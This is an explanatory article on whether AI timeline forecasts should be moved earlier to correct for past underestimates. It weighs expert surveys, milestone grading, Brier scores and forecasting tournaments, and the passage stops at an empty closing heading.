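# Correcting AI timeline forecasts for past underestimates of progress

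## The forecast to be corrected and the case for moving it earlier

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or have some effect on the world. Researchers, professional forecasters and members of the public have made such forecasts in surveys, in tournaments and on websites that pool predictions, and most of the dates have moved earlier over the past five years or so. Some forecasters think the dates are still too late, because AI systems have reached many milestones sooner than forecasters expected. A milestone here is a specific achievement whose date somebody forecast, such as a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. These forecasters argue that people who predicted milestones too late have probably made the same mistake with AI timelines, so we should move today's forecasts earlier.

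The forecast to be corrected is the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the world is comparable to that of the industrial revolution. People often correct forecasts for past errors. A client whose builder has overrun every quoted date adds a few weeks to the next quote. For AI, the correction moves the date earlier instead of later. It is also harder to make, because the builder has finished similar jobs before and nobody has yet built transformative AI.

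### What the forecasts are about

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the term transformative AI to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 defined it as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Modelers often turn this into something they can measure, such as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Because the definition concerns effects, a system that could do anything but was never used outside the laboratory would not meet it.

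Artificial general intelligence (AGI) refers to an ability, and people use the term loosely. Sarma and colleagues use it to mean systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, defines it by four conditions, including robotic manipulation. The career-advice organization 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and considers the Metaculus definition both too strict, because it includes robotics, and too lenient, because a system could satisfy it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

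Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest of these surveys. They define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as existing when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the same name for machines that can carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. That definition is much easier to meet, so HLMI dates from the two sources may not be comparable.

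AI Impacts also asks about full automation of labor, the point at which machines could take over every occupation. According to the LessWrong post *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, some participants got the HLMI question and others got the automation question. The answers are decades apart, although one would expect them to be similar because an occupation is a bundle of tasks. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in the latest edition of the survey the median date was 2042 for HLMI and 2098 for automation of all occupations, and that the surveyors could not fully explain the gap. 80,000 Hours guesses that respondents may picture a world in which people keep a few jobs, such as priest, that machines could do better, or that they may not have thought hard about the questions.

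None of these thresholds is the same event as transformative AI, which could come before or after HLMI. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists from when it is deployed and when its large social effects begin. They note that American manufacturing saw the productivity gains from electricity two to four decades after factories began to adopt it. Software spreads faster than electric motors, so the lag may be far shorter for AI. Transformative AI could even come before HLMI, if machines that automate scientific research change the world while they still fail at some human tasks. Using an HLMI date as the date of transformative AI is therefore an assumption, which the following example makes.

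### Reading a timeline distribution

A careful forecaster assigns a probability to each possible arrival date rather than naming a single year. Forecasters usually draw this timeline distribution as a rising curve that shows the probability that the event will have happened by each future year.

Take a forecaster who, in December 2026, holds the following view of transformative AI. Call it the running example.

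| Within | That is, by about | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 years | end of 2029 | 3% |
| 5 years | end of 2031 | 10% |
| 10 years | end of 2036 | 30% |
| 16 years | end of 2042 | 50% |
| 25 years | end of 2051 | 69% |
| 51 years | early 2078 | 90% |

The median is the date at which the curve crosses 50%, here 2042. The 10% date, 2031, matters to anyone preparing for an early arrival, because the forecaster sees one chance in ten that the event comes before it. The 90% date is 2078, with one chance in ten that the event has not happened by then. The curve also gives the probability of arrival by a fixed year, which is 30% for the end of 2036. Both readings matter later, because a modest shift in the median can mean a large change in the probability of arrival within a decade.

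The curve is lognormal, which means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. Its parameters are a median wait of 16 years and a spread, σ, of about 0.91. The probability of arrival within *t* years is Φ(ln(*t*/16)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For ten years, ln(10/16) is −0.47; dividing by 0.91 gives −0.52, and Φ(−0.52) is about 0.30. The 10% date is the median wait divided by 3.2, and the 90% date is the median wait multiplied by 3.2, so the late tail is long in calendar years.

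A lopsided curve also has no single "expected date". In the running example, the most likely moment of arrival is about seven years away, the median is 16 years and the average is about 24. Two people with this same forecast could therefore report "2033" and "2050". Under the lognormal, arrival is also certain eventually, whereas a real forecaster might reserve some probability for "never".

The running example's median comes from the latest AI Impacts survey, run in December 2024 and published in September 2026, but its spread is invented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and a combined forecast of 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047. Those are waits of about 4 and 24 years from 2023, a ratio of six, compared with 3.2 in the running example. Taken together, the researchers were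 therefore considerably less certain than the example's forecaster.

Using HLMI for the median also makes the example's forecast earlier. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* presents evidence that journalists and others have cited the HLMI dates far more often than the full-automation dates, and proposes a single estimate that combines both. Starting from 2098 instead would give a median wait of about 72 years to correct.

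### Calibration, bias and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten milestones a 30% chance of happening by the end of the year. If about three happen, she is well calibrated at that level. If six happen, she underestimated the pace of progress. Timeline distributions can be checked in a similar way. If they are well calibrated, then over many milestones about half should arrive before their median dates and about a tenth before their 10% dates.

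Bias is an error that runs in one direction on average, as opposed to scatter on both sides. Imagine two forecasters with four resolved milestones each. For one of them the milestones came three years early, three years late, two years early and two years late. For the other they came three, two, four and one years early. The first has errors that average zero, and no shift of her dates would help her. The second is late by two and a half years on average, and moving all her dates up by that amount would remove most of her error. (With long-tailed distributions the simple average can mislead. In the running example even a perfect forecaster would see arrivals come, on average, eight years after her median, because a few very long waits drag the average out.)

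The Brier score is the mean squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gave an event a 20% chance scores (0.2 − 1)², or 0.64, if it happened and 0.04 if it did not. One who always says 50% scores 0.25. Confident mistakes raise the score most, but it does not distinguish underestimates from overestimates. Giving 20% to an event that happens and giving 80% to one that does not both score 0.64. A poor Brier score alone is therefore no reason to move a timeline earlier.

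### The correction argument

The argument usually circulates as a remark in blog posts and comment threads, without its steps. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Past forecasts of AI milestones were too late on average.
2. The forecasters or methods behind today's timelines share that bias.
3. The bias applies to transformative AI as well as to the milestones.
4. Today's timelines have not already absorbed it.

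Therefore, forecasters should move today's timelines earlier.

The argument needs all four, but people who like the conclusion often defend only the claim about past forecasts. 80,000 Hours does this when it writes of the AI Impacts respondents, "Historically their estimates have been too pessimistic," meaning too late. Its example is simple Python code, which researchers surveyed in 2022 did not expect AI to write until around 2027. But 80,000 Hours does not draw the conclusion. It reviews five groups of forecasters, finds no group's dates especially reliable, and concludes that expert opinion leaves open whether AGI will arrive early.

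Stopping there is coherent, because unreliability and bias call for different corrections. If forecasters are merely unreliable, one should widen their distributions and leave the median alone, since only a bias justifies moving the whole curve. If the running example is widened until its 10% date is one-sixth as far away as the median, as in the 2023 survey, and its 90% date is six times as far away, the chance of arrival within ten years rises from 30% to about 37%. The 90% date moves to nearly a century away.

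Even the claim that past forecasts were too late depends on whose forecasts are counted. 80,000 Hours describes the heads of AI companies as "too optimistic historically", although it also counts them among the people most right about recent progress. Sarma and colleagues cite work by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on a "moving horizon", the tendency of forecasters to put AGI some 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The dataset was small, but if the pattern is real, early forecasters gave dates that passed without AGI, which is the opposite of the error the correction would fix. The running example's median, 16 years out, falls within that 15-to-25-year range.

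Today's forecasters may not share the bias, since most of them are not the people who made the earlier underestimates. AI Impacts draws a new sample for each survey, and for the latest one it invited researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. The bias could still carry over through a professional habit or the way the questions are asked. Forecasts also differ considerably between groups. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert answered 2030, the median superforecaster (a person with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in past tournaments) 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. A correction estimated from one of these groups would be the wrong size for the others, and might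 push their forecasts in the wrong direction.

The most principled objection is to applying the bias found in milestone forecasts to forecasts of transformative AI. Sarma and colleagues write that experts "necessarily lack track records on AGI prediction specifically", and they list the absence of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A proponent can reply that every forecast of an unprecedented event relies on the record for similar events, and that leaving the timeline alone assumes a bias of exactly zero, which nobody has measured either. The objection therefore weakens the case for the correction without making the uncorrected date any better supported. How much of the milestone bias to apply depends on how closely the milestones resemble transformative AI.

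Forecasters may also have already learned from their misses, though this clearly varies among them. The 1,580 researchers behind the 2042 median answered in December 2024, so their dates cannot reflect anything that surprised the field in 2025 or 2026. Portfolio adds that the surveyors think the sample probably under-represents staff at the frontier companies, who see new systems first.

Some forecasters, at the other extreme, revise every few months. The AI Futures Project is the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, in which a rapid self-acceleration of AI research begins in 2027. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that by April 2026 its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had moved his median for that event from late 2029 to mid-2028. In November 2026 he went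 further, writing that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Applying a milestone correction on top of that forecast would very likely count the same surprises twice.

He last moved his forecast in response to a report by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks inside the AI company Anthropic and concluded that development there runs, very roughly, twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and one skeptic told readers that the report "is missing too much". Forecasters who rely on the report are moving their dates earlier because of new evidence about speed, rather than to correct for a poor track record.

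Zvi Mowshowitz takes both sides in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter post on the reactions to METR. He thinks the moves toward earlier dates are in the right direction, and says that many of them "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since the AI companies had been describing their own pace for months. Yet he gives the track record no weight in deciding what to believe now: "Past predictive failures are not what is important. What matters is what happens next." He would have people forecast from the evidence on current systems. A defender of the correction would answer that the people looking at the evidence are the same people who misjudged it before. That objection holds only if the misjudgment is systematic and persists after they have noticed it.

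### The argument from coherence

A second argument for the same conclusion, often conflated with the first, is that a forecaster who expects to shorten her timeline later should shorten it now. If she gives 30% to transformative AI by the end of 2036 and is sure she will say 40% in a year, she has no good reason to wait. This follows from conservation of expected evidence, the theorem that a coherent forecaster's present probability equals the probability she expects, on average, to hold later.

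The coherence argument concerns the forecaster's expectations about her own future opinion. Evidence for it would have to show that her revisions are predictable in advance, and it can hold even if no milestone has arrived early. The correction argument depends on resolved milestones with both forecast and actual dates.

A forecaster's track record doesn't by itself determine whether she should expect to revise her current forecast. She may have repeatedly predicted milestones too late and expect no further revision, because she has already adjusted for those errors. Another forecaster may have an excellent record and still expect a revision, because she has not yet thought through a report on her desk whose contents she can guess.

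Falling survey medians belong with the coherence argument, although people commonly cite them as evidence for the correction. The AI Impacts median for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The subtitle of the latest survey includes the phrase "sooner than we thought", but HLMI has not arrived, so these medians can't show that any of the forecasts was too late. They show only that respondents moved their forecasts earlier three times, and the next change may not be in the same direction. The Metaculus median for AGI went from 50 years away in 2020 to 2033 as of February 2026, but over the last year of that period the median date became two years later. Evidence that forecasts were too late has to come from the narrower questions in the same surveys, about particular tasks that AI systems have since learned to do.

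## Checking the expert surveys against what happened

In the AI Impacts surveys, experts forecast when AI would be able to do narrow tasks ranging from folding laundry to writing a school essay, and anyone can compare those forecasts with what happened.

### The four surveys

In 2016 Katja Grace surveyed researchers who had published at the machine learning conferences NeurIPS or ICML. She repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and in October 2023 widened the pool to six publication venues. Portfolio reports 19,874 invitations and 2,052 replies for the December 2024 edition, with 1,580 replies left after the surveyors removed people they had invited by mistake. Other groups surveyed AI experts between 2016 and 2022, including Zhang and colleagues in 2019, but Grace's AI Impacts series is more useful here because she kept the questions nearly identical across editions.

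Scott Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly*, an Asterisk essay, that only 45 of the roughly 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016. The response rate fell from 21% in 2016 to 17%, then 15%, then 10%. Grace's team tries to limit the bias this could cause by paying respondents and keeping the invitation vague about the topic. But AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods reports that in 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. They also expected HLMI earlier than others did, so a full response would probably have produced a slightly earlier date. That part of any lateness comes from who answered, not from misjudging progress.

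Grace asked when each narrow task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system to do it within a year if it chose to. Half of the respondents received three fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for the task to reach each probability of being feasible. The other half received three fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability that the task would be feasible within each period.

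The medians for HLMI and full automation of labor moved as follows.

| Survey | Respondents | HLMI, 50% date | Full automation of labor, 50% date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 or 2138 |
| Summer 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The double entries reflect disagreements between sources. For HLMI in 2022, Portfolio gives 2059 and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2060. For full automation in 2016, that paper gives 2136 and Alexander gives 2138. Some write-ups put HLMI in the 2016 survey at 2056, which matches the 40-year median of the respondents who were given fixed probabilities. These differences are too small to matter here.

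The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 over eight years, and almost half of that drop came between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when ChatGPT was released. The forecast date for full automation moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier within about 15 months. Nothing that happened in AI between 2016 and 2022 explains a 28-year delay. Swings this large suggest that many respondents had no settled view, so a bias estimated from narrow tasks may not apply to their answers.

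### Scoring the 2016 list

The 2016 survey included 32 narrow tasks. Patrick Levermore (2023), writing for the research organization Rethink Priorities, checked in February 2023 which of them AI had achieved. A task was "feasible" if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so he counted forecasts that fell within five and a half years of the survey. He estimated that the experts had expected AI to achieve about nine of the tasks by February 2023. He judged that it had achieved ten, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15.

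The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Levermore then asked how they would have scored if all their dates had been later or earlier by a constant factor.

| Change to every waiting time | Brier score |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| None | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.29 |

(He gives the first score as 0.26 in his summary and 0.27 in the body.) This is the best evidence against the correction in the survey record. Someone who decided in 2016 that AI researchers were too conservative, and divided their predicted waiting times by 1.5, would have made the forecasts considerably worse.

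The test is coarse, though. For each milestone, Levermore took the highest of the three probabilities whose date had already passed, rather than fitting a curve. A milestone therefore counted as 50% if its 50% date was five years out, but as 10% if that date was six years out. Making the waits 1.2 times longer pushes five milestones past that cutoff at once. As a result, the scores jump for reasons that have little to do with the experts' judgment, and the test can't detect a small bias in either direction.

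It is also worth looking at where the 0.21 comes from. Levermore's table allows a reader to rebuild it. Seven milestones stood at 50% and contribute 0.25 each, whatever happened. The World Series of Poker stood at 90%, happened, and contributes almost nothing. The other 24 stood at 10% or less, and six of these happened, at a cost of 0.81 each. Those six account for about 70% of the total error:

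- making a video from a new angle out of existing footage
- transcribing speech
- writing simple Python code
- answering open-ended factual questions
- answering questions that have no settled answer
- explaining the moves of a game-playing AI

The experts' largest errors were underestimates, even though their overall count was about right. Rounding makes these errors look slightly larger, because for most of the six the experts' unrounded probability at five and a half years was closer to 15% than 10%.

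A Brier score of 0.21 isn't especially impressive either. A forecaster who expected nine of the 32 milestones to be met but had no idea which ones, and so gave each a 28% chance, would have scored 0.22. Levermore compares the experts with a random reshuffle of their own dates, which scored 0.31, and concludes that they had some sense of which areas would move fastest. But reshuffled dates contain confident mistakes, which the Brier score penalizes heavily, so beating them is easier than beating the flat 28%.

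Alexander graded the same list by whether each milestone arrived before or after its median date. He found six early and six late, "showing no consistent bias towards optimism or pessimism." The six early ones are the same six that account for most of the Brier score. The six late ones were phone banking, translation, StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry, and beating novices at Atari games after 20 minutes of practice. None of these had happened, and their median dates had passed or fell in the year he was writing. On a strict reading of his table, image grouping, sorting long lists and answering simple factual questions were also late, because they arrived up to a year after their median dates. That would make nine late and six early, and the 2016 panel would look slightly too optimistic about the speed of AI.

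The two graders worked separately and disagreed on only one of the 32 tasks. Levermore marked the high school essay as not achieved in February 2023, while Alexander marked it as achieved in 2023, the year the experts had predicted. The task requires an essay that earns high marks, so the result depends on the grader's standards. Alexander also contradicts himself on two tasks, video generation and speech transcription, which he lists as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey but not in his table for the 2022 survey.

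### Scoring the 2022 list

Grace asked about the same 32 tasks again in 2022, and this time the experts did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones that arrived before their median dates and none that arrived after. Eight of the nine fell outside the experts' 90% interval, meaning the experts had given them less than a 10% chance of happening so soon. If the video and transcription tasks count as achieved, as they do in his other table, eleven milestones arrived early.

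People who favor the correction tend to quote this result, but it is weaker than it looks. Alexander was grading in 2023, and the earliest median date on the 2022 list was 2024, for Angry Birds. No milestone could have been late yet, so the finding that none were late was certain in advance. Counting only achieved milestones will always skew the results toward early arrivals in this way.

The nine early arrivals also can't be counted as nine separate forecasting errors, because three of the tasks had already been done when Grace asked about them. The poker system Pluribus had beaten professional players in 2019, and Alexander dates image grouping and simple Python code to 2021, yet the experts' median forecasts were 2027 for poker and 2025 for the other two. Grace had kept these tasks so that the list would match the 2016 version. The respondents either did not know the state of the art or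 assumed the question must mean something harder. Their answers on these tasks can't show that they underestimated future progress.

Five more came from ChatGPT, which appeared about three months after the survey closed. The experts had placed these milestones four to ten years away, but the judges Alexander cites ruled that ChatGPT met them. The ninth was the high school essay. Alexander treats the ChatGPT group as a control for the trick-question problem, which is fair, since nobody had achieved those tasks at the time of the survey and the experts were still wrong by years. But a forecaster who failed to foresee one general-purpose chatbot would have missed all five, so the misses are not independent and statistically count as closer to one large miss than to five.

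The experts were also poor at predicting the order in which AI would master the tasks. Alexander puts the correlation between the predicted and actual order at 0.1 to 0.2. In 2022 they expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but it still hadn't done so when he graded the list.

### The same distance away

The two panels had similar expertise and answered the same questions, so the difference in their scores needs an explanation. Alexander's explanation starts from Platt's Law, a version of the moving horizon in which human-level AI is always about 30 years away. Respondents may choose a number of years that sounds right for a task's difficulty, such as a few for an easy task and ten for a middling one, instead of working out a date. Someone who thinks a task is "six years away" will say 2022 if asked in 2016 and 2028 if asked in 2022. If AI manages the task in 2023, the first answer looks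 accurate and the second far too late, although the same reasoning produced both.

Alexander tested this by measuring how far each median date slipped between the two surveys. If respondents were naming real dates, and had learned nothing new, the slip would be zero. If they were naming distances, it would be six years. The median slip was three years, halfway between the two. (The mean was only about one year, because the experts moved three tasks much earlier: publishable theorems by 29 years, the Putnam mathematics competition by 24, and a best-selling novel by 14.)

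His tables contain another hint that respondents were picking lengths of time that sounded plausible. The median wait was exactly ten years for 15 of the 32 tasks in 2016, and exactly five years for 16 of them in 2022. Answers that cluster on round numbers probably don't come from careful estimates. But the most common wait also halved, which a pure version of the theory does not predict, so respondents had noticed some of the progress, though not enough of it.

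If Alexander is right, the size of the bias depends on when someone asks the question. A correction estimated from the 2016 list would be close to zero, and one estimated from the 2022 list would be large. The theory also fits HLMI poorly, because the HLMI date did not slip as the milestone dates did. It stayed almost still between 2016 and 2022, while the wait shrank by about seven years, and it has moved earlier since then.

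The 2023 survey shows the same mismatch between the HLMI date and the task dates. The HLMI date moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months, while the dates for the 32 repeated tasks moved earlier by an average of one year, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* compares 18 tasks with 2016, and the 2023 experts gave 15 of them later dates than the 2016 panel had.

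### The lists in late 2026

Ten years have passed since the first survey, and 28 of its 32 median dates fall in 2026 or earlier, so the list can be graded much better now than in 2023. Interpolating between each task's 10%, 50% and 90% dates in the 2016 answers implies that about 19 of the 32 tasks should be feasible by now. The figure would be about 25 if AI had progressed 1.5 times as fast as the panel expected, and about 13 if it had progressed two-thirds as fast. The count in early 2023 was ten or eleven.

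Seven tasks show how much individual verdicts can differ. Both graders marked all seven as not achieved in 2023, but that doesn't tell us whether they have been achieved since.

| Task | 2016 median date | 2022 median date | Verdict on the 2016 date in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Match the top Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2027 | At least 24 years early if achieved, otherwise open |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | At least 39 years early if achieved, otherwise open |
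| Write a US Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | Falls due this year |
| Beat the best humans over 5 km | 2026 | 2032 | Falls due this year |
| Fold laundry as well as the best humans | 2021 or 2022 | 2027 | Late |
| Beat the best StarCraft players | 2020 | 2025 | Late |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Late |

Laundry, StarCraft and Angry Birds count as late on the 2016 list even if AI has done them since, because both graders found them undone after their forecast dates had passed. The dates for the two mathematics tasks haven't passed, so those tasks can only be early or undecided. If AI has achieved them, they are early by decades. One such result would outweigh all three late tasks in an average of years, since each of those is so far at most about seven years overdue. Counting tasks instead would give three late and one early.

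One could reasonably object to counting the games as failures, because the question was whether a top laboratory could do the task within a year if it chose to, and such a laboratory may have no interest in Angry Birds. Levermore says that his count is probably conservative because a task that no one has done may still be feasible. A defender of the correction could therefore drop the games, but should then also ask how much of the early success in text and code came from companies' extraordinary spending, which respondents in 2016 were not asked to foresee. Levermore concludes that progress was faster than forecast in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics.

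On the 2022 list, only the StarCraft and Angry Birds dates in the table have passed, so if AI has already achieved any of the other five tasks, it did so early. The 2023 list is even less ready to be checked, because the experts gave all but six of its 39 tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years, which puts many of the dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s. It also repeats the 2016 tasks, including any that AI had already done, so the nine that Alexander had graded as achieved would count as early a second time.

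### Question wording and averaging

Both graders used the answers of respondents who received fixed probabilities and named dates. Respondents who received fixed years and named probabilities gave answers that implied later dates for most questions. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for HLMI was 17 years away for the first group and 34 years away for the second. The published median of 2047 combines the two groups.

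The same thing happened with some of the narrow tasks. In 2016, people who named dates gave AI an even chance of producing a Top 40 song within ten years, while people who named probabilities gave it a 27.5% chance. Levermore checked ten tasks and found that the fixed-years wording, which asks for probabilities, gave later forecasts for five of them, the same for three and earlier for two.

This matters for the correction because the good score for 2016 comes from the half of the panel that tended to give earlier dates. Had he scored the other half, the experts' dates might well have looked too late. The wording can also move a timeline as far as a sizable correction would. If the December 2024 answers divide in the same proportion as those of 2023, the 2042 median in the running example is a blend of roughly 2037 and 2050. Using only the earlier group would cut the wait from 16 years to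 about 11, which is equivalent to dividing it by about 1.5.

The method of combining answers has a similar effect. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers, then takes the mean probability across respondents at each future date. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalyzed the surveys for AI Impacts in 2024, points out that both steps involve judgment calls and that using the median instead of the mean changes the results a great deal.

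For example, suppose three researchers have median waits of 10, 15 and 100 years, and each is about as uncertain as the forecaster in the running example. Taking the middle probability at each date gives a 50% date 15 years away and a 90% date 48 years away. Averaging the probabilities instead gives about 21 and 160 years. With averaging, the researcher with the 100-year median delays the 50% date by six years and more than triples the wait to the 90% date.

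Real answers also show this kind of gap. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first survey, the median response for full automation of labor was 100 years, while the combined curve from the same survey gives about 120 years. To correct "the expert forecast", a forecaster first has to choose a question wording and an averaging method, and should use the same choices for the milestones used to estimate the bias.

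## Checking forecasting tournaments and platforms

People who answer a survey have little reason to spend long on it. Tournaments and forecasting websites attract people who forecast regularly, and often reward them for accuracy. Many of their questions ask forecasters to predict the best score on a benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems) on a fixed date, so a forecast can prove too high or too low. This avoids the skew toward early arrivals that comes from grading the survey lists too soon.

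### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, paid users of the prediction platform Hypermind to forecast the highest score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025.

| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | Problems from mathematics competitions | 12.7% | 50.3% |
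| MMLU | Exam questions on academic and professional subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognizing actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. The forecasters had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was fast.

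The miss on MATH was large partly because of timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the question closed. The best score until then had been about 7%, so a day earlier the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters still underestimated the pace of progress, since they expected only 21% by June 2023, but the score on a single day is a poor measure of how large their bias was.

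Weak incentives may explain part of the miss. The prize money was roughly $80 per participant for each benchmark, spread over four years, and Hypermind's interface limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores in 2026 without that limit. The 2022 score was already at around the 75th percentile of their 2026 forecast.

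In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt 2023) reports that the best scores were 69.6% on MATH, a little below his median forecast, and 86.4% on MMLU, a little above it. The Metaculus crowd did marginally better than he did. Hypermind's users again missed by a wide margin, with a median forecast of 72.5% for MMLU. Two benchmarks are too few to establish that anyone is well calibrated, but they suggest that people who paid attention to the first year's failure could correct for it quickly.

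Sarma and colleagues say the contest showed that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and that machine learning researchers had become better calibrated by the second year. The evidence on researchers is weaker than they suggest. Nobody collected numerical forecasts from researchers in the first year, so Steinhardt judged their views from conversations and his own expectations. He suspects they looked better in the second year partly because they were asked for numbers and offered a reward for accuracy.

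### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The researchers in that second-year comparison took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related subjects. The participants worked in teams, answered 172 questions, and could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for written arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved.

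Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group of forecasters assigned to results that AI systems later achieved.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading comprehension test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
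| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These averages look worse than they are, because even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average only about 50% over many questions, if the figures are the chances of AI systems doing at least as well as they actually did. With four unrelated questions, a calibrated forecaster would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But the questions are related, since better language models raise all four results together. If they were effectively one question, the chances would be about one in ten and one in four. The superforecasters were therefore probably biased, but the evidence that the experts were is much weaker.

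The Olympiad result deserves less weight than the other three, because that question asked for a year and so had the same skew as the survey lists.

The superforecasters did not learn from a miss as quickly as Steinhardt seems to have. Before Minerva appeared, they gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts during the tournament, and at least one participant cited the first-year result of Steinhardt's contest as a reason not to underestimate progress again, but the increase was still too small.

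The tournament's forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. The tournament therefore doesn't support the idea that forecasters underestimate technological progress in general. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

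Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The success of the simple rules is weak evidence that the participants should have extended the trend lines for AI too. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes that success partly to questions about rare events that did not happen and quantities that change slowly. The AI benchmarks fit neither description. On MATH, in the summer of 2022, the slope of the trend would have depended almost entirely on whether the line included Minerva.

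The institute also wanted to learn whether short-run accuracy could show whose long-run views to trust. It divided the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, which gives little support for using short-range misses to correct long-range AI forecasts.

This result provides very little evidence about whether people who underestimate progress on AI benchmarks also predict transformative AI too late. The accuracy scores cover climate, weapons and energy as well as AI, and the long-run questions were about disasters, not when powerful AI would arrive. A participant who expected powerful AI soon could still have thought it safe.

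*What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports arrival dates from the same tournament. The superforecasters' median year for "advanced AI" was 2060, and the AI experts' was 2046. This meant one system that could pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn an old Atari game quickly. The group that did worse on the benchmarks had the later date, which is consistent with the correction argument. But only nine AI experts answered this question, and a comparison of two groups can't show that one error caused the other.

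Some of the superforecasters' long-range answers also contradict each other, according to Hadshar. In a survey after the tournament, they gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070. They gave the same event a 3% chance by 2100, although it cannot be less likely over the longer period. They also gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, while their median date for advanced AI was 2060. It is unclear which of these answers a correction should start from.

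### The Olympiad bet

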